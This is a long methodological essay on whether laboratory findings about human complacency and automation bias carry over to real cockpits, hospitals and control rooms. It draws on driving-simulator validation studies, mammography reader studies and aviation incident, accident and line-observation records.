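# Do Laboratory Findings on Automation Hold in Real Operations?

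## Automation findings from the laboratory and the question of transfer

Automation takes over work that people used to do. An autopilot holds an aircraft's altitude, hospital software checks a new prescription against a patient's other drugs, and a control system regulates the cooling water in a power station. People mostly stay on to monitor the automation, judge its advice and take over when it fails. In decades of experiments, psychologists have found that people check reliable automation too seldom, follow some of its wrong advice, and often respond late or badly when it fails.

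In a typical experiment, a student sits at a computer for an hour with an aid that monitors a set of gauges, and the experimenter makes the aid fail several times. An airline pilot or a power station operator may work for years without seeing a comparable failure. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, an article on why operators lose track of the systems they supervise, mentions systems that fail once in 10 million hours of use, which is 10,000 years of flying for a pilot who flies 1,000 hours a year.

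It is not obvious whether the student or the pilot would do worse. The student has recent proof that the aid can fail, while the pilot has long training, a colleague in the cockpit and his or her own life at risk. The question of transfer is whether a result from the student's hour in the laboratory also holds over the pilot's career. Psychologists usually discuss this as external validity, the extent to which a finding holds for people, tasks and places other than those studied.

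### Complacency, automation bias and failure response

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its real risk of failure warrants, usually while busy with other tasks. Somebody who glances at a very reliable autopilot only every few minutes may therefore be checking it as often as is sensible. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, which presents a questionnaire on people's tendency towards complacency, finds three elements that most definitions share: a person monitors an automated system, does so less often than some normative rate, and performs badly as a result. Researchers have often measured only the bad performance, counting people as complacent if they missed a failure or noticed it too late. This does not prove complacency, because a person who checks at the right rate can still miss a fault that occurs between two checks.

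Automation bias means relying on an automated cue or recommendation instead of seeking out and weighing information oneself. It leads to two kinds of error. An omission error is missing a problem because the automation did not flag it. For example, a doctor who would otherwise have looked up a dangerous combination of drugs signs the order because the hospital software gives no warning. A commission error is acting on wrong automated advice, as when the software recommends ten times the right dose and the doctor enters it, even though the patient's weight is in plain view on the chart.

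An omission error and a lapse of complacent monitoring can look identical to an observer, because in both cases nobody reacts to a fault. Parasuraman and Manzey's review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) treats the two as different manifestations of overlapping phenomena, with attention central to both. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, distinguish them by how the automation first fails after a long run of correct work. Wrong advice triggers automation bias, while missing advice exposes complacency. The terms are still used loosely. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* lists commission errors among the results of complacency, so anyone comparing two studies does better to look at what the participants did than at the label.

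Failure response is how a person notices that the automation has failed, works out what is wrong, and takes over. A person can do one of these well and another badly. For example, a pilot may notice a failure within a second and then misdiagnose it for ten minutes.

Researchers do not agree on what a failure is, either. Skraaning and Jamieson (2024), in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure*, argue that the field has explained the term so poorly that nobody can tell which failures are suitable for testing predictions about human responses. They describe three aviation safety events that do not fit too narrow a definition. The definition also affects the contrast between the student and the pilot. The pilot may never meet a failure if the term covers only broken components and software faults, but failures are much more common if it also covers an autopilot that works as designed in a situation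 where that is the wrong thing to do.

### The usual experiment

Most complacency experiments give people several tasks at once because complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for a person's attention, as Parasuraman and Manzey explain in their review. A participant might steer a drifting marker back to its target with a joystick, keep the fuel in several tanks at the right level, and also be responsible for a panel of gauges that an automated aid monitors. When a gauge goes out of range, the aid corrects it.

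The experimenter sets the aid's reliability beforehand. At 90 per cent, the aid handles 90 of every 100 gauge faults and misses ten, at moments the experimenter has chosen. Deliberately making the automation fail in this way is called failure injection. The two main measures are the detection rate, which is the share of these missed faults that the participant catches, and the response time. For comparison, another group, or the same people in another session, watches the gauges without the aid.

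In a hypothetical case, an aid handles 90 of 100 faults and misses ten. People using the aid catch five of those ten, while people without it catch 80 of the 100. Experimenters usually report the complacency effect as the difference between these detection rates, here 50% against 80%, or 30 percentage points. But the person and the aid together deal with 95 faults, against 80 for the person alone. Automation can therefore be worth having even if people monitor it badly, a point that much alarmed commentary on complacency omits. The effect also depends on how good the aid is. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes an experiment in which people caught more failures when the aid was less reliable, though even with a poor aid they caught fewer than by hand.

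Experimenters include many failures per hour to estimate detection rates more precisely. If 20 participants meet one failure each and ten notice it, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the detection rate runs from about 27 to 73 per cent. Ten failures each would narrow it a great deal. But participants learn from each failure that the aid is fallible, so by the fourth or fifth they are warier than when they began. The more precise estimate therefore describes a situation that hardly exists outside the laboratory. Wickens and colleagues instead studied the first failure after repeated good performance, a situation that does occur in real operations, and accepted a less precise estimate.

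### Laboratory tasks, simulators and real operations

Evidence on these effects comes from three kinds of setting. The simplest is the laboratory task, which a newcomer can learn in minutes or hours. Some of these tasks are simpler still than the one with the gauges. In the experiment reported in *How do humans learn about the reliability of automation?*, participants' only task was to classify vessels with the help of an automated aid. The authors note that operators in the field often have to divide their attention among several tasks. They conjecture that under a heavy load, people might stop keeping track of how the aid performs and rely on an earlier judgement of it. If they are right, a busier setting changes how people learn to trust the machine, and not only the size of the effect.

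A full-scope simulator replicates a whole control room or cockpit, with instruments driven by a computer model of the real plant or aircraft. The participants are professionals using displays and procedures they know, often in a crew. This answers the objection that laboratory studies test students on oversimplified tasks.

Even a very realistic simulator differs from real operations. Crews know that something will probably go wrong in the next two hours, because simulators are built for practicing failures. They also know that nobody will die and that somebody is watching them. A simulator cannot reproduce the twentieth quiet night shift in a row, which may be the most important difference for complacency.

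Real operations are ordinary work with real aircraft, patients and industrial equipment. No airline lets a researcher secretly disable a warning system on a passenger flight, so researchers must rely on failures that happen on their own and on any records of them.

Several things change together on the way from the first setting to the last:

- Failure rate: several an hour by design in the laboratory, perhaps none in a career at work.
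- Practice: minutes or hours for the student, years for the operator, nearly all of them with the automation working.
- Consequences: a student who misses a fault loses points, an operator may lose the plant or a patient.
- Other sources of information: the student often has one display, the pilot has separate instruments, engine noise and the radio.
- Colleagues: the student usually works alone, whereas Cooke, in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, places automation failures in a system of several people and several machines.

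The differences between the laboratory and real operations do not all affect monitoring in the same direction. Rare failures should make it worse, while high stakes should make it better. A second source of information gives the operator another chance to catch what the aid missed. Years of practice could improve an operator's sense of when the automation is likely to go wrong, or only add reasons to trust it. A colleague may catch the error, or each of the two may assume that the other is checking.

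Parasuraman and Manzey's review bears on two of these differences. It concludes that complacency and automation bias occur in experts as well as novices, that simple practice does not overcome complacency, that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, and that automation bias can affect teams as well as individuals. This is evidence that professionals are not immune. The other three differences remain, however, because an expert in an experiment still faces the failure rate and stakes set by the experimenter. The net effect of all five differences cannot be worked out by reasoning alone.

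### Predicting behaviour and testing a theory

Some psychologists would say that worrying about transfer misunderstands what experiments are for. The standard statement of this view is Mook's *In Defense of External Invalidity* (1983). Mook argues that experimenters often don't intend to generalize from the laboratory to the world. Instead, they create artificial conditions to test whether people behave as a theory predicts they will under those conditions. Chow (1987), in *Science, Ecological Validity and Experimentation*, quotes Mook's summary as "Prediction goes the other way". An artificial finding can also show that something can happen, even if it rarely does. When experimenters do generalize, the artificiality may strengthen the conclusion. If students who have just watched an aid fail three times still miss the fourth failure, that is more striking than the same lapse in somebody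 who has never seen it fail.

Mook defended artificial experiments by arguing that they don't have to be realistic. Chow thinks this concedes too much, because a test often needs an artificial experiment. Chow's example is a wet freeway, which could be explained by rain or by somebody washing the road. Wet streets in a nearby town would closely resemble the freeway, but they would fit either explanation. Wet leaves at the top of a ten-metre tree would favour rain, even though they look nothing like a freeway. The more closely new evidence resembles the original phenomenon, the less it helps to choose between rival explanations, because all of them were devised to fit that phenomenon.

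The argument applies quite well to automation. A pilot who missed a fault may never have looked at the gauge, or may have looked without registering what it showed. Incident reports seldom show which happened. In a laboratory, but not in a cockpit, an experimenter with an eye tracker can make the fault appear only while the participant is looking straight at the gauge, and then see whether people still miss it.

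Chapanis (1988), in *Some Generalizations about Generalization*, considers the problem from the perspective of an engineer who has to design something. Chapanis rejects the beliefs that basic research generalizes better than applied research and that general findings are immediately useful for design. The abstract lists what limits generalization: unrepresentative participants, too little training before measurement begins, a poor sample of tasks and situations, the wrong outcome measures, long-term changes in the world of work, and distortions introduced by the measurement itself. Most of these limits apply to the student with the gauges. To predict behaviour in one particular application, Chapanis recommends making the study as much like the real situation as possible. For findings that hold across a wide range of situations, Chapanis recommends building variety into the studies and repeating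 earlier ones with different people, variables or procedures.

Chapanis asks for similarity because he wants to know what will happen in a particular control room, while Chow calls it counter-productive because he wants to know which explanation is true. Their positions are mostly compatible because they want different things from an experiment. In *Beyond External Validity*, a consumer research paper, Calder, Phillips and Tybout (1983) took a position similar to Mook's. They held that external validity matters relatively less than other kinds of validity when the aim is to test a theory.

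Chow and Chapanis still differ on who has the burden of proof. For Chow, a difference between a new situation and the experiment is no reason to doubt that a theory applies unless there is a theoretical reason why the difference would matter. On Chapanis's principle, dissimilarity is itself a ground for caution. The dispute matters less for automation, because theories of attention and trust give reasons to think that failure rate and workload, which differ between laboratory and field, change how people monitor. Doubt about transfer is therefore legitimate by Chow's standard too.

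Mook's defence also does not cover most uses of automation findings. Chow describes an "agricultural model" of research, in which the experimenter spreads a fertilizer on a test plot to learn whether farmers should use it. The experiment tests the treatment of practical interest, so it is fair to ask whether the plot resembles the farm. Much automation research is of this kind. Parasuraman and Manzey offer their model partly as a guide to design options for reducing complacency and bias in working systems, and an airline could act on their conclusion that training does not prevent automation bias. Such claims need to be checked against field evidence. Field results are less of a threat to the underlying theory. If complacency arises because manual tasks compete for attention, then its absence among operators with nothing else to do would count against a blanket warning about complacency but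 not against the theory.

Mitchell (2012), in *Revisiting Truth or Triviality*, compared laboratory and field effects across areas of psychology. Laboratory results from industrial-organizational psychology, the study of people at work, predicted field results most reliably. Social psychology effects most often changed sign in the field, and large effects held up better than medium and small ones. Replication Index's *Social-Psychology Textbook Audit* (2019) cites this comparison to criticize a textbook that relies heavily on laboratory experiments. Automation research is closer to the study of work than to social psychology, which is mildly encouraging. But a subfield's overall record is a weak guide to any single effect, and the reversals show that even the direction of an effect needs checking.

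The philosopher Reiss objects to framing the problem in terms of internal and external validity. Reiss argues that this framing encourages the false idea that researchers must establish a causal claim about an experimental system before they can make an analogous claim about the real one. Evidence from working cockpits and hospitals can directly support conclusions about pilots and doctors, including conclusions not found in any laboratory study.

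## What counts as agreement between laboratory and field

Suppose that students in an experiment miss half of an aid's failures, and that pilots at work miss a tenth of comparable ones. A sceptic can call the experiment misleading because the two rates differ so much. A defender can reply that the experiment got the main result right, because both groups missed more failures with the aid than without it. They disagree about whether the results must match in size or only in direction, and it would have been better to settle this before anyone collected the field data.

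Driving researchers have had to say explicitly what counts as agreement between laboratory and field, because they can test the same person in a simulator and a real car on the same day and compare the results. Most of their standards also apply to automation, and so do the mistakes they have made in using them.

### Absolute and relative validity

Blaauw (1982), in *Driving Experience and Task Demands in Simulator and Instrumented Car*, compared a simulator at the Dutch research organisation TNO with a car fitted with recording equipment. Inexperienced and experienced drivers drove both along a straight road. They had to control their speed and lane position, sometimes freely and sometimes with instructions to be accurate.

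Absolute validity means the simulator and the road produce the same values. Relative validity means the values differ, but a change in conditions (such as an inexperienced driver instead of an experienced one) shifts them in the same direction and by a similar proportion. Blaauw reported good absolute and relative validity for speed control. Lane keeping had only relative validity, because drivers wandered more in the simulator than on the road.

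*Driving Simulator Validation Studies* (Blana, 1996), a review of comparisons between simulators and real driving, gives the figures from Blaauw's study. Lane position varied more in the simulator, whichever vehicle people drove first. Its standard deviation was 16.7 cm in the car and 31.9 cm in the simulator for those who began in the car, and 19.3 cm in the car and 28.8 cm in the simulator for those who began in the simulator. Speed, however, depended on the order. People who began in the car averaged 104.1 km/h in it and 109.8 km/h in the simulator, while the others averaged 101.2 km/h in the simulator and 107.0 km/h in the car. Both groups drove nearly 6 km/h faster in their second vehicle, and the average over the two orders was about 105.5 km/h for each vehicle. If Blaauw had sent everyone onto the road first, this effect of order would have looked like a difference between simulator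 and road.

Blaauw blamed the poor lane keeping on the simulator's fixed base, because drivers could easily see the view rotate when the car turned but could not feel the car drift sideways. Blaauw also found that the wandering persisted even with the shortest possible delay between steering and the picture's response. However, when Kappé and Korteling repeated the experiment in 1995 on a newer TNO simulator, the difference in lane keeping disappeared. The old simulator had shown drivers a scale model, while the new one showed computer-generated images, and Blana suspects that the scale model had caused the poor lane keeping. If so, Blaauw's lane-keeping result applies to that simulator rather than to simulators in general.

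The distinction predates Blaauw's paper. In 1966, Wheaton and colleagues examined absolute and relative correspondence in a simulator for overtaking and car following, and found little absolute correspondence but a good deal of relative correspondence. But later validation studies mostly adopted Blaauw's version. Tenkink's experiments at TNO are a simple example of relative validity. Drivers slowed down when obstacles stood closer to the road, both on a test track and in the simulator, although they drove slightly faster in the simulator throughout.

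Blaauw found a sharper difference between experienced and inexperienced drivers in a simulator than in a real car. An artificial setting can therefore exaggerate a real effect. Blana describes a possible reason, from a study by Duncan. Drivers in a simulator seem to work close to the limit of their abilities, so any extra demand shows up in their driving, whereas drivers in a real car have attention to spare. The usual complacency experiment also gives people several unfamiliar tasks at once. If Duncan is right, such an experiment could show the correct direction of an effect but overstate its size in practised operators.

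### How often simulators agree with the road

In *Driving simulator validity*, Kaptein, Theeuwes and Van der Horst (1996) surveyed studies from TNO and elsewhere. They concluded that, in medium-quality simulators, route choice generally reaches absolute validity, while speed and lateral control reach only relative validity. This is mildly encouraging for experiments on automated advice, since a driver deciding whether to follow a message sign's advice does not need to feel the car move. But a bad route usually delays a driver by only a few minutes, so the result is weak evidence about advice on which a life depends.

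A later and larger review is less favourable. Wynne, Beanland and Salmon (2019), in *Systematic review of driving simulator validation studies*, collected 44 direct comparisons between simulated driving and driving on a road. The simulator achieved absolute or relative validity in about half of them, and the results were not valid in a third. Wynne and colleagues found no straightforward relationship between a simulator's realism and its validity. A full-scope control room simulator therefore needs its own comparison with real operations, however good the replica is.

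How often laboratory and field results agree depends on the measure. Knapper, Christoph and colleagues (2015), in *Comparing a driving simulator to the real road regarding distracted driving speed*, list 16 earlier studies of speed. They often had to infer from published data whether a study showed validity. By their reading, 11 showed relative validity and four showed neither relative nor absolute validity. Two of those four concerned driving at night, and one of the two dealt with sleepiness. This is a concern for automation research because a sleepy driver at night resembles an operator on a long, quiet shift more than most participants in driving studies do.

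Blana found that experimenters had credited the same TNO simulator with absolute validity for speed in one study and only relative validity in another. She concluded that a validation applies only to studies much like the one already done.

Of the 12 validation studies that Blana compared in detail, only one checked the simulator against ordinary road users. Most of the others used an instrumented car, often with an experimenter inside. Blana cites Evans's distinction between driver performance, meaning what a driver can do, and driver behaviour, meaning what a driver actually does. Evans held that nobody can study behaviour in a simulator or an instrumented car, because drivers in both know they are being watched. Complacency is a matter of behaviour in this sense, so an observed flight can show that a pilot is able to check every instrument, but not that he or she does so when unobserved.

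### Testing for the same values

Researchers have often claimed absolute validity after a statistical test failed to find a difference between the simulator and the road. In one example from Blana's review, Harms (1993) compared driving speeds in a Swedish simulator with speeds on the road. The p value was just above 0.06, slightly over the conventional limit of 0.05, so the study counts as showing absolute validity for speed. With a few more drivers, the same difference might have been statistically significant, which would have counted against absolute validity.

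A non-significant result can mean that the two settings agree, or that the study was too small to detect a difference. Groeger and Murphy (2020) make this point about the whole literature in *Driver performance under simulated and actual driving conditions*, and the studies in Blana's comparison had only 20 participants on average. Conversely, with enough data, a test will detect differences too small to matter to an engineer. Some researchers, including Alicandri and colleagues in 1986, have raised the significance threshold from 0.05 to 0.10 to make missing a difference less likely. This helps a little, but it still treats the failure to detect a difference as evidence that there is none.

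An equivalence margin deals with both errors. Before collecting data, researchers state the largest difference that would not matter in practice. Afterwards they calculate a confidence interval for the difference between the settings, and claim absolute validity only if the whole interval lies inside the margin. A 90 per cent interval corresponds to the usual 5 per cent test. A small study produces a wide interval that will probably extend beyond the margin, so researchers can no longer obtain agreement by testing too few people.

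Knapper and colleagues' data show how much a finding of equivalence depends on the margin chosen. Sixteen people drove a route near The Hague twice in real traffic and a simulated copy of it twice. On the motorway, with no extra task, they averaged 101.1 km/h on their first road drive and 104.3 km/h in the simulator. The difference was statistically significant, and Knapper and colleagues rejected absolute validity. But their figures imply a 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference of roughly 0.8 to 5.5 km/h, which would support a claim of equivalence if the margin had been set beforehand at 6 km/h, but not at 5 km/h. Order may also have contributed to the difference, since 12 of the 16 drove on the road first, and Blaauw's drivers went faster in whichever vehicle they drove second.

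The margin has to come from how someone will use the result, and statistics alone cannot determine it. A hospital might ask how many additional missed warnings per thousand prescriptions would change its decision to buy a system.

Laboratory and field results can also agree on average but differ in spread. Blana notes that average speed in simulators often matches the road, but speed varies more from moment to moment in the simulator. For responses to failure, the spread may matter more than the average, because the slowest drivers are the ones who crash. Two groups of drivers could both average three seconds to take over from a failing system, even if nobody in one group took more than four seconds and one driver in twenty in the other took more than ten.

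### Testing for the same effect

Relative validity concerns the effect of changing from one condition to another, so it requires at least two conditions in each setting. The relevant quantity is the setting-by-condition interaction, the effect in one setting minus the effect in the other. In one part of their experiment, Knapper and colleagues had people find their way with either a navigation system or a paper map. On the road, people averaged 2.5 km/h faster with the map than with the navigation system (47.5 versus 45.0 km/h). In the simulator, they averaged 0.7 km/h faster with the map (49.0 versus 48.3 km/h). The interaction, taken as the simulator effect minus the road effect, is 0.7 − 2.5 = −1.8 km/h.

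This interaction was not statistically significant and both effects had the same direction, so Knapper and colleagues took the result as support for relative validity. That is standard practice in this area of research, but it is too generous. The effect in the simulator was less than a third of the effect on the road, and their own definition requires a "comparable amplitude". With 16 drivers, the test had too little power to show whether the effects differed in size. In another part of the experiment, they tested whether phone conversations affected driving differently in the two settings. They counted a p value of 0.052 for mean speed on 50 km/h roads as agreement, and a p value of 0.049 for variation in speed on 100 km/h roads as disagreement. Those values are too close to support different conclusions about transfer.

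The remedy is again a margin, this time for the interaction. The researcher states how much the laboratory and field effects may differ, then checks whether the confidence interval for their difference stays within that limit. The researcher also needs to show that there is an effect. If an aid makes no difference to monitoring in either setting, the results match, but no laboratory effect has carried over to the field.

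### The choice of scale

Even perfect measurements of the laboratory and field effects may not settle whether they are the same size. In the earlier hypothetical example of a gauge-monitoring aid, people missed 20 per cent of the faults when they watched the gauges themselves and 50 per cent of the aid's failures when they relied on it. Suppose the corresponding figures for operators in a real control room are 4 per cent and 10 per cent.

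| Measure | Laboratory | Field |
|---|---|---|
| Missed without the aid | 20% | 4% |
| Missed with the aid | 50% | 10% |
| Ratio of misses | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Difference in misses | 30 points | 6 points |
| Odds ratio for missing | 4 | 2.7 |
| Ratio of detections | 0.63 | 0.94 |

The aid multiplies misses by 2.5 in both the laboratory and the field, so the effect held exactly as a ratio, but as a difference it shrank to a fifth of its laboratory size. The odds of missing a fault, meaning the number of misses per detection, rise from 0.25 to 1 in the laboratory, which gives an odds ratio of 4. In the field the odds ratio is about 2.7. Using ratios does not settle whether the two settings agree, because the answer also depends on whether we count the faults people missed or the ones they caught. The last row of the table counts the faults caught, and there the aid cuts detections by more than a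 third in the laboratory but by only about 6 per cent in the field.

The usual statistical methods each imply a scale, which is easy to overlook. Analysis of variance, which most driving studies use, compares differences. Logistic regression, a common method for outcomes such as hit or miss, compares odds ratios. The definition of relative validity refers to a similar proportion, which suggests ratios. With enough data, an analysis of variance would therefore show a strong interaction in the invented example, and researchers would reject relative validity even though the ratio of misses is the same in both settings.

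The right scale depends on the question. A control room manager needs the difference in miss rates, because it gives the number of additional missed faults. The laboratory result predicts 300 per thousand, but the figure in the plant is 60. A psychologist whose theory is that reliance multiplies the chance of overlooking a fault should look at the ratio of misses. But ratios become unreliable when misses are rare. If the field figures came from 50 faults in each condition, they would represent two misses by hand and five with the aid, and one more miss by hand would lower the ratio from 2.5 to 1.7.

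Real operators will usually have low error rates, so this problem will affect most comparisons between automation experiments and the field. The only good protection is to report the raw rates in both settings and specify the scale before seeing the field data.

### Group averages and individual people

An airline might use a laboratory result to choose between two warning systems, or a laboratory test to identify pilots who need more training. Choosing between systems requires only that group averages shift in the right way. To identify pilots, the test has to rank individuals in the same order as their performance in the cockpit would, and it can fail to do this even when the averages agree perfectly.

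Groeger and Murphy tested this kind of prediction with 30 licensed drivers. Each drove a simulator built around a full-sized car, a desktop version with the same software, and a real car on a route through town and suburbs. In the simulators they dealt with seven situations, such as a pedestrian stepping into the road. On the real drive, a professional assessor marked their faults under the rules of the Irish driving test. The two simulators agreed well, with drivers' overall scores correlating at 0.63. But the correlation between simulator score and number of errors on the road was 0.05 for the desktop version and 0.11 for the full-sized one. Eleven drivers committed faults dangerous enough to fail the test, and they had done no worse than the rest on any of the simulated tasks.

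This is weaker evidence against simulators than it looks. With 30 people, a correlation of 0.11 has a 95 per cent confidence interval from about −0.26 to 0.45, so a moderate relationship remains possible. The simulators also recorded measures such as reaction time and distance to the car ahead, whereas the assessor judged errors, and Groeger and Murphy concede that the assessor's marks are less precise. In Kotilainen's study, by contrast, a set of simulator measures explained 64 per cent of the variation in how well people drove on the road. That figure is probably too high, because a regression with several predictors fits its own sample better than it would fit new drivers. Still, the contrast suggests that how well a simulator predicts an individual's driving depends heavily on whether researchers measure the same thing in both settings.

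Groeger and Murphy found that a person's performance in one simulated driving situation predicted little about their performance in most others, and they suggest that driving consists of many largely separate skills. If monitoring automation also consists of separate skills, a student's score on a complacency test that uses a panel of gauges may not predict that student's score on a different laboratory task, let alone a pilot's behaviour in flight.

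### Mammograms in the clinic and in the laboratory

Medicine allows a comparison that driving does not, because a radiologist can judge exactly the same image at work and in an experiment. In *The "Laboratory" Effect*, Gur, Bandos and colleagues (2008) had nine experienced radiologists read screening mammograms in a laboratory. Each radiologist's set mixed images that they had read in the clinic with images that none of the nine had read there, and it contained more cancers than ordinary screening would. The researchers compared the laboratory decisions about whether to recall women for further examination with the original clinical decisions.

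On average, the radiologists did significantly better in the clinic, and they differed less from one another there. This kind of laboratory test on past images, called a reader study, would thus have underestimated both the skill of these radiologists and their consistency as a group.

Soh, Lee and colleagues (2013), in *Screening Mammography*, got a different result in an Australian screening programme. They gave each of ten expert readers 200 examinations that the reader had reported in the clinic during the previous five years. Five readers judged their cases again once at their usual workplace and once in a laboratory that imitated it, with each woman's earlier mammograms available both times. The other five read theirs in the laboratory without earlier mammograms.

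The researchers measured agreement between the old and new decisions with Kendall's coefficient of concordance, which runs from 0 for no agreement to 1 for perfect agreement. It averaged 0.72 at the usual workplace and 0.73 in the laboratory, and fell to 0.69 without the earlier mammograms. Five other experts read one set of images twice under identical laboratory conditions, and their agreement with themselves was only 0.77, so 0.73 is close to the best anyone could expect. Comparisons between laboratory and field in other subjects could use a baseline of this kind, because the values are hard to interpret without one. In six of the 15 comparisons for individual readers, however, agreement was moderate rather than acceptable by the researchers' criteria.

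Soh and colleagues found that where accuracy differed significantly between the test and the clinic, it was higher in the test. Gur and colleagues found the reverse. Soh and colleagues point out that Gur's radiologists had computer-aided diagnosis in the clinic but not in the laboratory. Their lower accuracy in the laboratory may therefore have been partly due to the loss of that tool.

Soh and colleagues' selection of cases may explain the higher accuracy in their tests. They aimed to give each reader ten cancers that the reader had caught in the clinic and ten that the reader had missed, although five sets contained fewer misses. This fixed the clinical detection rate for the sample at or somewhat above 50 per cent. A reader who normally finds most cancers would tend to improve on a second look, because the sample contains an unusually high share of that reader's misses. Soh and colleagues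 consider other causes, including stricter judgement in the clinic, where national guidelines limit how many women readers should recall. They note that this should have produced more false alarms in the test, but it did not.

Both studies mainly concern absolute validity. Neither compared the same two ways of working in both the clinic and the laboratory, so neither shows whether an improvement measured in a reader study would be equally large in practice. Laboratory estimates of every radiologist's accuracy can be off by the same amount and still show correctly which of two methods is better.

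### Taking back control of an automated car

Direct comparisons that involve automation are rarer. *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) reports a simulator experiment on how long drivers need to take back control when the car asks them to. In the experiment, 26 people drove at a simulated 70 mph, with and without a distracting task (Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, *Over to You, Automation*, 2017). Drivers responded more slowly with the distracting task, and their response times varied more.

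In *Transition to Manual*, Eriksson, Banks and Stanton (2017) compared how long drivers took to hand control to the car and to take it back, in a simulator and on the road. A different group of drivers did the road test, using Autopilot in a Tesla Model S. Their task matched as closely as possible the simulator condition in which people only watched the automation. The distributions of transition times in the simulator and on the road correlated strongly for both kinds of transition. The researchers concluded that the simulator is a valid tool for studying automated vehicles.

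The evidence supports a narrower claim, because two distributions can correlate strongly even when the times differ considerably. Suppose that four drivers in a simulator need 2, 3, 4 and 6 seconds, and four others on the road need 4, 6, 8 and 12. The sorted lists correlate perfectly, although the road times are twice as long. Showing absolute validity would require an interval for the difference in seconds. Showing relative validity would require the distracting task in both settings, but the road comparison matched only the condition without it. Because different people drove in the two settings, the data also cannot show whether a driver who is slow in the simulator is slow on the road.

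The transitions were also not critical, because the car prompted the driver to pay attention when nothing had gone wrong. An experiment on failure response depends on the driver noticing a problem that the automation has not announced. Agreement between laboratory and field on prompted transitions is weak evidence about how drivers respond to such problems.

### Correlations across psychology

If direct comparisons are scarce for automation, one might look at psychology as a whole. Anderson and colleagues (1999), and later Mitchell, whose comparison favoured research on people at work, correlated laboratory and field effect sizes across many topics. A high correlation means topics with large effects in the laboratory tend to have large effects outside it.

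Such a correlation does not change when all the effects grow or shrink by the same proportion. If every field effect were exactly half the laboratory effect, the correlation would be perfect, even though every laboratory estimate would be twice the field effect. The correlation can also stay high when one effect reverses direction in the field. Suppose ten effects have laboratory sizes of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0, and nine are the same in the field, but the effect of 0.2 becomes −0.2. The correlation across all ten is still 0.95.

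Someone who knew only the correlation would feel safe applying any of the ten findings, including the one that does harm in the field. The correlation gives a reasonable starting guess for an effect that nobody has yet examined outside the laboratory, but it cannot show whether the complacency finding is the harmful one.

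## Choosing field evidence and allowing for its gaps

Most of the available records of what happens in real cockpits were made for purposes other than studying complacency. Airlines and regulators collect data to prevent or explain accidents, and those purposes determine which events they record. If a pilot skips a check on an autopilot that is working perfectly, these records may not show it.

Most of the examples here come from aviation, because it has all the main kinds of records. Hospitals and power stations have similar records, with similar gaps.

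### Voluntary incident reports

The best-known collection of incident reports is the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) in the United States. Pilots, air traffic controllers, dispatchers, cabin crew, mechanics and drone crews can file reports, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, pays for the system. NASA runs it because the FAA recognised that its own enforcement role would discourage people from trusting the system, according to *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program* by AOPA, a pilots' association. NASA (2017) counted more than 1.3 million reports since 1976.

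The FAA also offers reporters limited immunity, and AOPA points out that pilots can still qualify for a waiver of the penalty when the FAA already knows what they did. A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude while a controller is watching therefore has a strong reason to file, but one who ignores a working autopilot for twenty minutes does not, and probably doesn't realise there is anything to report. As a result, most complacency is probably missing from the database.

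Incident reports are better evidence about intentions, because only the pilot can explain that he or she meant to change the heading but turned the airspeed knob by mistake. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group (2013), a panel from the FAA, industry and universities, valued the reports for this reason in *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems*, its study of how airline crews use automation. The panel also warned that reporters write from memory, have no training as observers and decide for themselves how much detail to give. Airlines run similar schemes, called Aviation Safety Action Programs, in which a committee may interview the pilot afterwards. Those reports often explain more but are harder to obtain. Some airlines refused to share theirs with the panel because such reports had become part of a civil lawsuit after an accident.

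Even a trend in the number of reports can mislead. Almost 60 per cent of the ASRS reports that the panel studied involved an aircraft straying sideways from its route. The panel plotted these cases by month and found a peak around the end of 2005, when Atlanta and Dallas/Fort Worth had introduced a new kind of departure route. The number of cases declined at about the time those departures stopped. Someone using the number of reports to measure how carefully crews monitor their automation would have mistaken the peak for a sudden, widespread lapse in attention.

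### Accident investigations

Accident investigators combine flight recordings, wreckage, maintenance files and interviews, so they usually know far more about an event than a single reporter does. But the crew may be dead, and the working group notes that investigators usually cannot reconstruct the crew's intentions, decisions and use of automated systems with much confidence. A recording may show that the automatic throttle disconnected and that nobody moved the throttles for half a minute, but not what either pilot was looking at or thinking.

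People tend to fill this gap with hindsight. Those who know how an event ended generally overestimate how predictable the ending was and judge the behaviour that led to it more harshly. For example, a skipped check looks like complacency after a crash but attracts no comment if the flight landed normally.

Data on ordinary flights can correct for some of this. An approach is unstabilised if, for example, the aircraft is still much too fast or too high shortly before landing. In the observations that the working group used, 87 per cent of unstabilised approaches ended in a landing within all the limits and another 10 per cent in a safe landing outside some limit. The crew broke off the approach in the other 3 per cent. So although an unstabilised approach looks like an obvious warning in an accident report, the crew had probably seen earlier ones end safely. Crashes are too rare to show up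 in a sample of this kind, so continuing such an approach may still multiply the risk of a crash many times over.

Investigators also differ in what they look for. If a report does not mention overreliance on automation, the investigators may have ruled it out or may never have considered it. The reported proportion of accidents involving overreliance therefore depends partly on how many investigators looked for it.

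### Line observations

In a Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA), a trained observer sits in the cockpit on a random sample of ordinary flights. The observer uses a standard form to record errors, threats such as thunderstorms and equipment malfunctions, and how the crew handled them. Most of these flights are uneventful, so they show how often crews make errors that have no consequences.

Like Evans's drivers in instrumented cars, the crews know they are being watched. They presumably follow procedures more closely than usual, so LOSA should understate how often they skip checks. A high rate of skipped checks is therefore convincing evidence, but a low rate could simply reflect the observer's presence.

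Crews may often skip checks even when they are being observed. The working group read observers' notes on the period before take-off and found that observers had rated some crews' use of automation as outstanding when the crews had done little more than follow the required procedures. The group took this as a hint that incomplete compliance may be normal. However, the observers may have been generous, and in nearly 40 per cent of these cases their notes did not explain the rating. The observers also came from the airlines under audit, so standards probably varied between airlines.

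Observers can see a pilot make a callout or move a hand, but they cannot see whether a pilot looking at a display is paying attention to it. Line observations can therefore test whether crews carry out their checks, but not whether those checks would catch a problem.

Another way to learn about ordinary flights is to survey a sample of pilots. GAO, the auditor that works for the US Congress, called NASA's survey of airline pilots a successful proof of concept, but found that NASA could not restart it without fixing some of the survey's methods. Surveys are also less useful for studying complacency, because people cannot count the faults they failed to notice.

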